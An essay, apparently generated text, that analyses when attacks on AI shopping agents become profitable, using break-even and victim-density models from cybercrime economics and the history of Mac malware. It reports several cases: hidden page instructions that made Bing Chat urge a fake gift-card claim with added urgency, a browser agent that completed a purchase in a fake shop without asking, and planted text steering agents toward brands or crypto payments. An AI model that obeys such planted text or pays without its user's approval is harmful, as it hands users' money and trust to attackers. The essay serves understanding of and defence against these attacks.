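# When attacks on AI agents become worth launching: the economics and the forecast

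## What makes an attack on an AI agent worth launching?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions for a user, such as opening web pages, comparing products or buying them. Until recently most people knew language models as chatbots, which answered questions but did not act for the user. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and asks for approval before sensitive steps. By December OpenAI had extended Dots to its $20 monthly plan, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), and a Dot could send email and make purchases through the accounts its user had connected.

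People mostly use AI agents for errands. An agent asked to find a Saturday swimming class opens the websites of local pools, reads the timetables and books a place. An agent asked which dishwasher to buy reads a dozen reviews and recommends two models. Another orders the week's groceries and pays with a stored card. In each case the agent reads pages that strangers wrote, and the user never looks at most of them.

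Some of those strangers want part of the user's money. Whether many of them will attack agents is mainly an economic question, but it depends first on what a web page can do to an agent.

### How a web page can mislead an agent

The method that security researchers discuss most is indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, to make the system serve the attacker instead of its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named and first described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). People already knew that a user could get a chatbot to break its rules by typing the right words. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that someone else could supply those words through a page the chatbot fetched.

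*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors on Schneier on Security, explains why prompt injection works. Conventional software keeps a program separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and nothing in the model's design marks which part has authority. Schneier and his co-authors conclude that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, and that defenders should assume it will happen and limit what an agent can do afterwards.

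Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which sat in a sidebar of the Edge browser and could read the page the user had open. They put instructions in a comment in the page's code, which browsers don't display, and Bing Chat followed them. In one test it told the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and urged them to hurry and claim it through a link. It had only been instructed to convince the user about the prize, and it added the time pressure itself. The researchers ran these tests on their own pages, so they showed that the attack worked but not how often it would work on strangers.

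Recommendation manipulation has a more modest aim, which is to make an AI system recommend a product or site it would otherwise rank lower or leave out. A seller, or someone the seller pays, does this by shaping the content the system reads. Sometimes they use indirect prompt injection, with a hidden line that tells any AI reader to name a certain brand first. They can also leave out the instructions and fill the web with flattering comparisons, hoping the agent takes them at face value. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could make search chatbots hide particular sources or produce undisclosed advertisements.

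An attacker can also simply lie to the agent, as one would to a person. In *Scamlexity*, published in August 2025, the security company Guardio tested this with a fake Walmart shop that a website-building AI had produced from a single prompt. The testers opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs it found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the stored address and card details and completed the order without asking. In others it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio did not say how many runs went each way, and it makes scam-detection software, so the test is good evidence that the trick can work but not of how often it does.

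The testers also started with the agent already inside the fake shop, but a real thief would have to get it there. Visa, the card network, says a thief might do this by manipulating the results that a shopping agent sees, offering prices far below the market rate and building a storefront that passes automated checks. Once the agent had paid, the thief would use the card details for other purchases.

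### A public weakness that criminals were slow to use

Security researchers have known since February 2023 that a web page can hijack an AI system, and the underlying flaw is still there. But *Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, observed that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and from speculation about what criminals might do. Proofpoint's guess is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

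Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. But these pages may never have earned their owners any money, and an attack that earns nothing is unlikely to spread.

Greshake and colleagues suspected from the start that an attack needing so little skill and money would give attackers "economic and practical incentives" to use it. But the incentive also depends on how much the attack brings in compared with the attacker's other options.

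### The break-even condition

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives the general rule that an attack made for money must gain more on average than it costs. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims worth attacking and turning access into cash. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also argues that mass attacks must be profitable in expectation, so a rare large payoff doesn't justify a scheme that loses money on average.

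For attacks on AI agents, one can write the rule as a break-even condition:

N(pgk − c) − F > what the attacker's best existing scheme earns for the same effort

The left side is the expected profit. The table gives each symbol with an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | agent visits that the attack reaches | 10,000 |
| p | chance of success per visit | 1% |
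| g | money moved per success | 30 dollars |
| k | share of that money the attacker keeps | one half |
| c | cost per visit | 1 cent |
| F | fixed cost: what the attacker spends once, before the first victim, on tools, skills and infrastructure | 500 dollars |

N is easy to overestimate. It counts only agents' visits to pages the attacker controls or has altered, which are far fewer than all the visits agents make. The chance p is usually the product of several chances. If one agent in five follows the planted text, and one user in twenty then approves the payment the agent proposes, p is 1%. Asking for approval before paying, as Dots do before sensitive steps, can therefore cut p sharply even when the model follows the planted text.

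A successful attack moves money, measured by g, but the attacker may not keep all of it, because banks reverse many fraudulent transfers and accomplices take a cut. The step that turns the attack into money the attacker can keep is called the cash-out, and k measures how much is left after it.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers fed invented news to AI agents that trade on financial markets, and one falsely optimistic item made an agent place orders worth about 16,000 dollars. The researchers measured only the orders, but they calculated that an attacker who bought just ahead of them would earn about 10 dollars per agent. This is an extreme case, in which g is very large and k is less than a tenth of one percent. The scheme might still pay, since producing and posting the item costs almost nothing and the same item reaches every agent on the same news feed. Two hundred agents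 would bring in 2,000 dollars.

With the invented values in the table, 10,000 visits at 1% make 100 successes. Each success moves 30 dollars, of which the attacker keeps 15, so 1,500 dollars come in. The visits cost 100 dollars and the fixed cost is 500, which leaves a profit of 900 dollars. In the formula:

10,000 × (0.01 × 30 × 0.5 − 0.01) − 500 = 10,000 × 0.14 − 500 = 900

A security researcher could call that a working, profitable attack. But suppose it takes a month to set up and run, and the same attacker already earns 2,000 dollars a month from an old scam, such as text messages about fake parcels. Switching would then lose the attacker 1,100 dollars. The profit an attacker gives up by leaving a scheme that already works is the opportunity cost, and it is why the right side of the condition is not zero. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) applied this reasoning to crime, assuming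 that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and the theory does not require perfect calculation.

So the same attack can be worth launching for one person but not another. A newcomer with no scam already running would be glad to get the 900 dollars.

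Some terms affect the profit more than others. If somebody gives the attacker the tools for free, F falls to zero and the profit rises to 1,400 dollars, which is still less than the old scam earns. With F back at 500 dollars, doubling the visits raises the profit to 2,300 dollars and doubling the success rate raises it to 2,400 dollars, and either change is enough to make switching worthwhile. But if fewer than about one visit in 1,500 succeeds, each visit costs more than it brings in on average, so reaching more agents only increases the loss.

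Fixed cost also affects when attackers switch to a new attack. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models attackers who must pay a large sum up front to develop each new attack. Their best policy is to keep using the old attack until it no longer gives a satisfactory return, and the paper reports supporting evidence from two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. Those attacks exploited ordinary software flaws, where building a working tool takes scarce expertise. Planting a paragraph on a web page takes much less, so F may do less to delay attacks on agents, and more of the delay may come from the old scams still being profitable.

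### Criminals, sellers and saboteurs

Google researchers, who also assume that attackers weigh costs against benefits, searched a large archive of public web pages for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. The people who planted the instructions had very different motives, and the break-even condition fits some of them much better than others.

Criminals want to steal money, or things they can sell, such as card details and passwords. Every term of the condition applies to them, and they are the people most likely to be making money some other way already.

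Attacks are easier to make profitable for sellers who want an edge over competitors. Google found businesses whose web pages contained text telling AI assistants to promote them over their competitors, and at least one of these texts appeared to come from an automated tool for search engine optimization, which helps pages rank higher in search results. These sellers already run websites, so each additional visit from an agent costs them almost nothing. They make their money through ordinary sales, so they don't need a separate way to turn the attack into cash.

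Suppose the shop gets the same 10,000 visits and 1% success rate, and each success is the sale of a 30-dollar item on which it makes 15 dollars. After paying a marketing firm 100 dollars for the text, the shop comes out 1,400 dollars ahead. It gives up nothing, because its normal business continues. The criminal, with the same traffic and success rate, did better to stay with the old scam. This calculation leaves out the damage to a known brand if customers find out, which could be large, but many online sellers have no brand to damage.

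The profit calculation doesn't explain attacks by pranksters and saboteurs. Google found invisible text that told AI readers to change their tone of voice, and commands that would have deleted all the files on a user's machine, though it thought those commands unlikely to succeed. Neither earns the attacker anything, so g is zero and the expected profit is negative whatever the other values are. Governments can also have motives other than profit. In one scenario from Greshake and colleagues, a state plants instructions where journalists or whistle-blowers are likely to encounter them, so that a chatbot coaxes out their real names.

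An economist can stretch the theory to cover such people. Becker counted an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", and Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers whose reward is admiration on hacker forums. In principle, amusement or spite could take the place of g. But nobody can measure spite in advance, so the condition cannot predict when a saboteur will act. Herley separates financial from non-financial attacks for a related reason, which is that the non-financial attacker often has everything he wanted once he gets in and never has to turn access into money. An angry website owner may therefore attack agents years before a thief could profit from doing so.

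## Why do most attacks that are possible never happen at scale?

Thieves pass up most of the attacks open to them, and did so long before AI agents existed. Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio spent years studying why. Most internet users neglect even basic precautions, yet most come to no harm. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Herley asked "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" and suspected that economics would explain it better than technology.

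Herley argued that there are too few criminals to attack everyone persistently. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, the two billion people then online would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most people would never face a persistent attacker. Criminals have to choose, and they usually choose attacks that reach many people cheaply. Security textbooks often imagine one attacker who tries method after method on one user until something works. Any weakness is fatal in that model, but it can't describe a whole population.

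### Scalable attacks and a million dogs' names

A scalable attack is one whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets. Phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that imitate a bank or shop to get passwords, is the standard example, because sending two million emails costs little more than sending one million. Other attacks take work for each victim, such as finding out where the victim went to school, standing close enough to read a screen, or keeping up a correspondence for weeks. Herley estimates that most types of attack are not scalable, although people mostly see the ones that are.

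An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth more. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley added that the attacker must also be able to tell who is worth more. Wealth and fame help because they are concentrated in a few people whom outsiders can often identify, but nearly everyone else is not worth the effort.

Some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing it will open an occasional bank account. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley argued that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name takes ten minutes to find and one in 10,000 opens an account. One person would then need about 80 working years to find a million names, and those names would open a hundred accounts.

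A careless person can be safe because other people are careful. An attacker who targets one person needs only that person's weakest point, but an attacker who targets a crowd has to pay for every attempt that fails. Florêncio and Herley call the crowd's collective protection a sum-of-effort defence. If there are too few careless people to cover the cost of trying everybody, even the most careless escape.

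Getting into an account also doesn't guarantee getting the money. Banks reverse so many fraudulent transfers that a thief with a stolen bank password often recruits a money mule, who receives the transfer and sends the money on by a route that nobody can reverse. A mule can receive one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, while stolen passwords are plentiful. He cited reports of criminals selling the passwords for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

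Herley wrote before language models could do the work on each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers used to have to reach many people to recover their setup costs, and couldn't tailor the attack to each person because that took human labour. A model does that labour cheaply. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish for about 70 cents of computation, and argues that this makes small, previously unprofitable victims worth attacking.

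In the dog example, if a model could find each name for a cent, a million names would cost 10,000 dollars, and breaking into a hundred accounts might repay that. But cheap labour doesn't make bank transfers harder to reverse, so the difficulty of cashing out still limits many of these schemes.

### How victim density works

The search for victims may be the most important limit on attacks against AI agents. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* works out what that search costs a criminal, and shows that it limits attackers much more than one would guess.

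He first divides targets into viable and non-viable ones. A viable victim is a target from whom the attacker can extract money. A rich target isn't necessarily viable, because a thief who has a millionaire's bank password but can't move the money irreversibly has wasted his time. Victim density, written d, is the share of viable victims among all the targets the attacker could approach.

Each attempt on a non-viable target costs the attacker c and brings in nothing. Herley calls these targets false positives, a term from medical testing. With the symbols of the break-even condition, each viable victim leaves the attacker gk − c, and going after everybody makes money only if

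d > c / (gk)

A hypothetical attack that costs one cent per target and wins 15 dollars from each viable one breaks even when one target in 1,500 is viable. If each attempt instead took five dollars' worth of someone's time, one target in three would have to be viable. Few populations have that many viable targets, so an attacker with substantial costs per target has to choose which ones to attack.

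Picking depends on signals that can be seen from outside, such as a person's address, job or employer. Herley assumes that the attacker combines them into a score, and that viable targets tend to score higher, with a lot of overlap. The attacker then sets a cut-off and goes after everyone above it. If h is the share of viable targets above the cut-off, and w the share of non-viable targets that also land there, the expected return from N targets is

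N × [d·h·(gk − c) − (1 − d)·w·c]

An attacker who lowers the cut-off for choosing targets reaches more victims but also wastes more attacks. The best cut-off is where the expected gain from attacking one more target equals the expected loss. Many viable victims fall below it, so a sensible attacker leaves them alone.

Herley considers an attacker with fairly good signals who, shown one viable and one non-viable target, scores the viable one higher nine times out of ten. A success earns nine times what a failure costs. In a population of 10,000 where one person in ten is viable, the best strategy catches 818 of the 1,000 viable people and wastes about 1,640 attempts on the others. If only one in a hundred is viable, the best strategy catches 34 of the 100 and wastes about 130 attempts. A tenfold drop in the density of viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

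When viable victims are rarer, an attacker has fewer of them to find and can profitably pursue a smaller share of them, because the same signal is weaker evidence that someone is viable. Suppose one person in 100 is viable, and nine out of ten people who show a certain signal are viable. If only one person in 100,000 were viable, about 0.9% of the people who show that signal would be. (Herley gives 0.09%, but his shortcut formula is too rough for a signal this strong.) When viable victims are that rare, the attacker must wait for much stronger signals, which few of them show.

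At very low densities the losses become enormous. The table gives Herley's results for the same attacker, right nine times out of ten.

| Density falls from | to | Net gain per success, as a multiple of the cost of a failure | Victims fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 45 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | about 3,500 |

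At a density of one in 100,000, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 viable victims. If a success is worth 100 times the cost of a failure, the attacker in the table can profitably pursue only a handful of them. The exact factors depend on Herley's assumption that scores follow bell curves, but the direction of the effect does not.

Better signals would help attackers find victims, but attackers can only learn those signals by studying victims they have already found. Herley calls this a Catch-22. An attacker can also run out of money before succeeding. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs 20 dollars and one in a thousand succeeds, so an attacker with 10,000 dollars has a 60% chance of spending it all before the first success, which would be worth 20,000 dollars.

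This also answers the question in his title. The first email of a "Nigerian prince" scam costs almost nothing to send, but each reply leads to a laborious correspondence. A more believable story would draw more replies, mostly from people who would back out before paying. A ridiculous one puts off everybody except the most gullible, so the scammer spends less time on people who won't pay.

### What 350 million spam emails earned

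This argument holds only if c, the cost of an attempt, is more than trivial. If attempts cost nothing, the attacker has no reason to choose among targets and should try everyone. Herley gives spam as the closest real case, and it is one of the few for which researchers have measured the success rate.

In spring 2008, a group of computer scientists got inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely). Among other things, Storm sent emails advertising an online pharmacy. It passed orders to its computers through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of them. They changed the orders so that links in some of the emails led to a copy of the pharmacy site that they had built. The copy accepted no names or card numbers, and the researchers counted a visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale.

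In 26 days Storm's computers tried to send almost 350 million of these pharmacy emails. They produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12 million emails, worth 2,731.88 dollars in all. The researchers thought they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which implies sales of about 7,000 dollars a day for the whole network, and about 3.5 million dollars a year if the campaign never paused. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 sales, and the researchers warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. But Herley quotes a similar figure for another botnet, which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners 2.7 million dollars.

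The hypothetical attack in the break-even condition succeeded on 1% of visits, more than 100,000 times as often as Storm's emails. Storm's rate was viable only because sending cost so little. If the pharmacy kept half of each sale, as the researchers assumed, every million emails earned the spammer about four dollars. Spam-for-hire services charged around 80 dollars per million, so anyone using them would have lost heavily. The researchers therefore guessed that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. Even for spam, a small cost per email was enough to make the attack unprofitable for most people.

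Planted text on a web page is like spam in that each additional reader costs the attacker almost nothing. More importantly, though, a spammer can choose how many emails to send, while someone who plants text has to wait for agents to visit the page.

### When few of the visitors are agents

Suppose a page gets a million visits a month. One visitor in a thousand is an AI agent, and one agent in a hundred has a way to pay, follows the attacker's planted text and gets the payment past its user. These numbers are invented, but they make the victim density one in 100,000, where Herley's model is least favorable to attackers. The attack succeeds ten times a month and, at 15 dollars each time, brings in 150 dollars.

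Traffic figures don't settle the first of those shares. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, found that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025 (cited in Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, 2026). That count includes crawlers that gather training data or build search indexes, which have no money to lose, but it probably misses agents that run in an ordinary browser and look like people.

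Whether the other 999,000 visitors matter depends on what each one costs the attacker. If the attacker hid the text on a page that people already visit, they cost almost nothing, and Herley's search problem mostly disappears. Profit then depends on the total number of victims, and the 150 dollars a month has to cover the fixed cost and compete with the income from the old scam. But if the attacker paid an advertiser one cent per visit, the million visits cost 10,000 dollars, and the attack loses money.

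Human visitors can also put an attack at risk, because any of them might notice the planted text and report it. Mass attacks attract attention quickly. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported sending spam, 81% appeared at some point on a single widely used blocklist. Those added during the study were typically listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions.

Agents also differ in which model they run on and whether they ask before paying, so text that misleads one may do nothing to another. Herley calculated that an attacker with real costs per target finds 17 times fewer victims if the same vulnerable people belong to twenty groups, each needing a different attack, than if one attack works on them all.

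Sellers who want a recommendation escape most of this, because a human visitor to their page is a possible customer and wastes nothing.

### If a site can recognise an AI visitor

A good reply to the density argument is that a website may be able to tell that a visitor is an agent, since an agent reveals more about itself than Herley's dog owner does. The attacker could then show planted text only to agents, without searching for them.

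Two studies from 2026 support this. Wang and her colleagues... 

built a test website on which seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. The agents used real browsers, and several shared the same one, so the browser alone was a weak clue. Their behaviour was a strong one. Some pasted text where a person would type, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse towards it. A program that Wang and colleagues trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's own bot detection caught one.

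In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up websites behind common anti-bot defences and sent six agents to them between January and May 2026. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from humans, and from each other, by technical traces in the connection and the browser. They did not need to watch how the agents behaved. Agents that tried to disguise themselves often stood out more.

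Both are laboratory results. In the first study, the agents' sessions outnumbered the humans' by about 13 to one, whereas humans are the large majority on the real web. If a detector caught every agent and wrongly flagged only 1% of people, then with one agent per thousand visitors it would flag about ten people for each agent. Those false flags would be a serious nuisance for a shop that wants to block agents, but they would matter little to a thief who targets agents with invisible text, because the people flagged wouldn't see it.

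I find the reply convincing on the narrow point that a site can often spot an agent,

 but an agent is not yet a viable victim. The site can't see whether the agent has a stored card, or whether its user checks purchases. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), researchers asked whether a site could at least work out which model drives an agent from its actions alone, and they cite earlier work showing that an attacker who knows the model can aim at its particular weaknesses. That would undo some of the protection that variety gives.

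A site can identify agents only after they visit, so a thief who paid a cent for each visit has already paid for the humans. Recognition does reduce the risk of exposure, since people never see the planted text, and it lets a criminal keep running an old scam on human visitors while trying a new one on agents. Some attackers' pages already try to identify AI visitors. Recognition removes much of the work of finding agents, but the invented example still has only ten viable agents a month. That shortage is also why agents' market share matters to a criminal deciding whether to switch to agents.

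### Criminals who enter losing trades

Many criminals evidently launch attacks that don't pay, contrary to the assumption so far. Herley and Florêncio gave the best account of why in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), where they argued that the average phisher earns about as much as he would in a legal job he could get.

Their model comes from the economics of fishing. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so boats keep arriving as long as fishing pays better than other work. Each boat leaves fewer fish for the rest, and past a certain point more fishing brings in a smaller total catch. Phishers likewise share a limited pool of money that careless people can lose, and nobody can keep newcomers out. A victim who has lost money once also becomes more careful with what is left. If E is the total effort of all phishers, H(E) the money they take at that effort, and a what a unit of effort would earn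 elsewhere, newcomers stop arriving only when

H(E) / E = a

People keep taking up phishing until it pays no better than their other options. Cheaper tools leave phishers worse off as a group. The first to use them profit for a while, but then others follow, effort rises and the total take falls. Herley and Florêncio concluded that a growing number of phishing emails may be a sign of failure, as when trawlers stay out longer because fish are scarce.

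The researchers estimated that phishing cost Americans 61 million dollars a year, about a fiftieth of the survey firm Gartner's figure. Measurements suggested that about 0.37% of the 165 million Americans online typed a password into a phishing site each year, and the researchers assumed that half of them lost 200 dollars each, the median loss in one survey. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, and dividing the money among them gives about 540 dollars each. The researchers warned that the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and it describes phishing as it was in 2008. Their criticism of the larger estimates has held up better than any single number could, because it rests on arithmetic. In one identity-theft survey, a single doubtful claim of 485,000 dollars would have raised the estimated national loss from 15.6 billion dollars to 27.9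 billion.

People keep entering a trade like this because they expect to earn more than they will. Newcomers hear stories of easy money, and some stay because, like gamblers, they hope to get lucky once. Those who give up phishing can sell tools and services to newcomers, which may pay better. The trade can therefore stay busy even though most people in it lose, as long as new people keep joining.

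So a forecast based on profit should use the profit an attacker expects on the left side of the break-even condition, and this may be far above the profit available. Reports of hijacked agents could attract people to an attack that loses money, and someone could sell them kits for it. Planted pages might then multiply years before anyone earned much from them, so the number of such pages would be weak evidence of how profitable they are.

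The right side changes too. If the average phisher earns no more than an ordinary wage, he gives up little by trying something new, so the opportunity cost that deters a successful scammer hardly deters him. Agents would also be a target that few others had exploited. In Herley and Florêncio's model, the first arrivals earn good profits until others catch up, which took about four years in one of their historical cases, the English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships in the 1620s.

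The total stolen has a clearer upper limit than the number of attempts. New attackers can plant as many pages as they like, but together they can't take more than the viable targets can lose, and each extra attacker splits the same sum further. A forecast of losses can therefore still rely on victims, cash-out and costs, but a forecast of attempts also has to allow for attackers who misjudge all three.

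## When do criminals move from an old target to a new one?

For most of the 2000s, criminals wrote malware (malicious software) for Windows and left Apple's Macs alone. Macs had plenty of exploitable flaws, and in 2007 researchers published a batch of them as the Month of Apple Bugs. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, later judged that criminals' long delay in attacking Macs probably had nothing to do with a shortage of ways to break in.

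Criminals were usually said to leave Macs alone because too few people owned them. In 2008 Adam O'Donnell, who worked for the security company Cloudmark, turned this into a formula for how common Macs would have to be before attacking them was worthwhile. With small changes, the formula gives the share of a page's visitors that would have to be AI agents before a criminal did better by attacking agents than people. We can use Mac malware since 2008 to test how far to trust the formula.

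### How many Macs would be enough?

*When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to model which kind of computer attackers target and which kind users protect. According to a 2012 Forbes article by Andy Greenberg, reproduced by MacSurfer, O'Donnell assumed that every computer is worth the same to an attacker, that everyone without a Mac runs antivirus software that blocks 80% of attacks, and that no Mac owner runs any.

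Suppose there are 600 computers, of which 500 run Windows and 100 are Macs. An attack on Windows gets into 100 computers, because antivirus stops it on the other 400. An attack on Macs also gets into 100, because nothing stops it. The attacker has no reason to prefer either. In general, if f is the share of computers that aren't Macs and v is the value of infecting one computer, the two attacks pay equally when

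(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The v cancels, which leaves f = 5/6. Macs therefore become worth attacking when they make up one sixth of all computers, or about 16.7%.

Below that share, criminals should ignore Macs even though nobody protects them. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an extreme case, with Macs at 4% of the market and Windows at 85%. If four out of five attacks on Macs fail, Windows remains the better target until it stops about 99% of attacks.

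The threshold depends heavily on how good Windows antivirus is. If it blocks a share b of attacks, the threshold is (1 − b)/(2 − b).

| Share of Windows attacks blocked | Mac share at which Macs pay as well |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 88% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Better protection on Windows makes Macs attractive sooner, even if nothing about Macs has changed. (In 2011 Computerwoche reported O'Donnell as saying that the threshold would be about 6% if antivirus caught 90% of attacks, but the formula gives 9%.)

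### Flashback arrived ahead of schedule

In the spring of 2012, a Trojan (a program that poses as something harmless) called Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation. Macs then made up about 11% of computers (;login:'s *Musings*, 2012), well short of the threshold.

O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus had become more effective than he had assumed. Greenberg cited a March 2012 test in which the worst product caught 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples and the best caught 99.7%. If antivirus blocks 93% of attacks on Windows, the threshold is a 6.5% market share, which Macs had passed years earlier. The threshold would be 11% if antivirus blocked about 88%.

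One can make the formula fit Flashback in several ways, and a single outbreak isn't enough evidence to tell which is right. A laboratory score overstates real protection, because some people don't run antivirus. If one Windows user in five had none, a product that caught 93% of malware would block only 74% of attacks, and the threshold would rise to 20%. Estimates of the Mac's share also vary. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put it at roughly 7% worldwide, while the Finnish security company F-Secure had put it at around 15% in the United States. And if an infected Mac were worth 1.6 times as much to a criminal as an infected Windows machine, the threshold would be 11% even with O'Donnell's original 80%.

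Flashback did not show that attacking Macs was profitable either. It replaced people's search results with advertisements meant to pay the criminals for each click. Symantec estimated that over three weeks the botnet showed more than 10 million advertisements, drew about 400,000 clicks and earned 14,000 dollars. Only about 10,000 of the infected Macs were running the advertising software, so the full botnet might have earned millions of dollars a year. But advertising networks check for fraud before they pay, and Symantec concluded that the criminals apparently never collected the money, which would make k zero in the break-even condition.

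A larger problem for the formula is that most attackers kept targeting Windows. In O'Donnell's model, all attackers prefer Windows on one side of the threshold and, if nobody protects Macs, all prefer Macs on the other. Fortune (2011) reported that in the autumn of 2010 the security company Sophos was seeing one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows. By April 2012, Kaspersky's count of Mac malware had risen from almost nothing in 2003 to around 250, compared with tens of millions of samples for Windows.

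Competition among criminals should have made the move from Windows to Macs earlier and more gradual. In Herley and Florêncio's fishing model, crowding lowers everyone's earnings, so some Windows criminals would have earned more by attacking Macs long before the two targets were equally rich. Attacks on Macs would then have grown roughly in line with the number of Macs. They stayed far below that level, so something else must have been holding criminals back.

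### What if users also choose?

O'Donnell took market share as given. In a 2016 model by Daniel Arce, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, users choose which platform to join while attackers choose which to attack, and neither group switches all at once. Users want the platform with the most other users, because people can share files and developers write more programs for it. A successful attack takes those benefits away.

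Let s be the first platform's market share, and let q1 and q2 be the chances that an attack succeeds on the first and second platforms. Share counts twice for attackers, because a bigger platform gives them more people to hit and also lets each infection spread further. They are indifferent between the two platforms when

s² × q1 = (1 − s)² × q2

which gives

s / (1 − s) = √(q2 / q1)

A platform that is four times as easy to break into therefore ends up half the size of its rival, with a third of the market. Both platforms keep some users and suffer some attacks.

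The formula fits real market shares poorly. Arce cites figures from April 2016 that gave Windows about 91% of personal computers and Macs 7.5%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For the formula to produce that ratio, Macs would have to be about 147 times as easy to break into as Windows. In 2012, Antti Tikkanen of F-Secure told Scientific American that he saw no big difference in security between recent versions of the two. Arce's model leaves out price, software and what people used at school, all of which affect which computer they choose.

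The direction of the model's effects is more useful than their size. When a platform becomes safer, it gains users, and the extra users draw more attackers, so security can increase the share of attacks aimed at that platform. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, reaches a similar result when the companies also choose how hard to defend themselves. In that version, attackers value market share only because it determines how many people they can attack at once.

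A company that made its AI agent hard to mislead could win customers and then attract more attackers than a careless rival. The effect is probably weaker than for operating systems, because people gain much less from using the same shopping agent as their neighbours than from using the same document format as their colleagues.

### Routes and ready-made tools

In 2011 there was a minor boom in fake antivirus programs for Macs. The best known, Mac Defender, told people their machine had a virus and asked for a credit card number to remove it. Many commentators attributed the boom to the Mac's growing market share, but F-Secure thought that was only half of the explanation. It pointed out that criminals had also found a way to manipulate Google's image search so that its results led people to their pages. In its view, the incentive to attack Mac owners depended on the Mac's share multiplied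 by the number of people criminals could reach this way. F-Secure predicted that the boom would end when Google fixed the search.

Criminals found another route into Macs within a year. The Flashback malware infected them through a flaw in Java, a system for running the same program on different kinds of computer. Oracle, which owns Java, had already released a fix, but Apple took another 48 days to pass it on to Mac owners.

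The fake antivirus business also needed no new way to collect money from Mac owners, because their credit cards worked just like Windows users'. *ChronoPay Fueling Mac Scareware Scams* (Krebs, 2011) connected the scams to an established payment processor.

Other kinds of crime needed much more preparation. SecurityWeek argued in 2011 that the Windows malware trade had taken twenty years to develop its division of labour. Some people turned software flaws into working attacks, others assembled these into kits, forums sold the kits, and botnet operators used them. There was no comparable trade in Mac malware. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that criminals who moved to a new system had to learn new skills, buy new software and even pick up new slang, which produced "quite a bit of inertia". Tikkanen added that without a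 market in Mac malware, attackers had to build their own tools, and few could.

There was a little trade in Mac malware. In May 2011 the Danish security company CSIS found a kit for sale, Weyland-Yutani BOT, that built password-stealing Trojans for Macs. In 2012 two people told the editor of ;login: that an underground market for Mac malware existed, but neither would go on the record.

O'Donnell's formula leaves out these costs, as he admitted to Greenberg. It compares what two attacks bring in after someone has paid for both.

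### Mac malware by subscription

The missing market took about another decade to develop. In 2021 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had a level of malware the company found unacceptable (Slashdot, *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*). In April 2023 researchers at Cyble found a Telegram user selling access to Atomic macOS Stealer (MacRumors, *Atomic macOS Stealer Malware Can Steal Keychain Info, Files, Browser Wallets*, 2023). A stealer copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the criminal, who uses or sells them.

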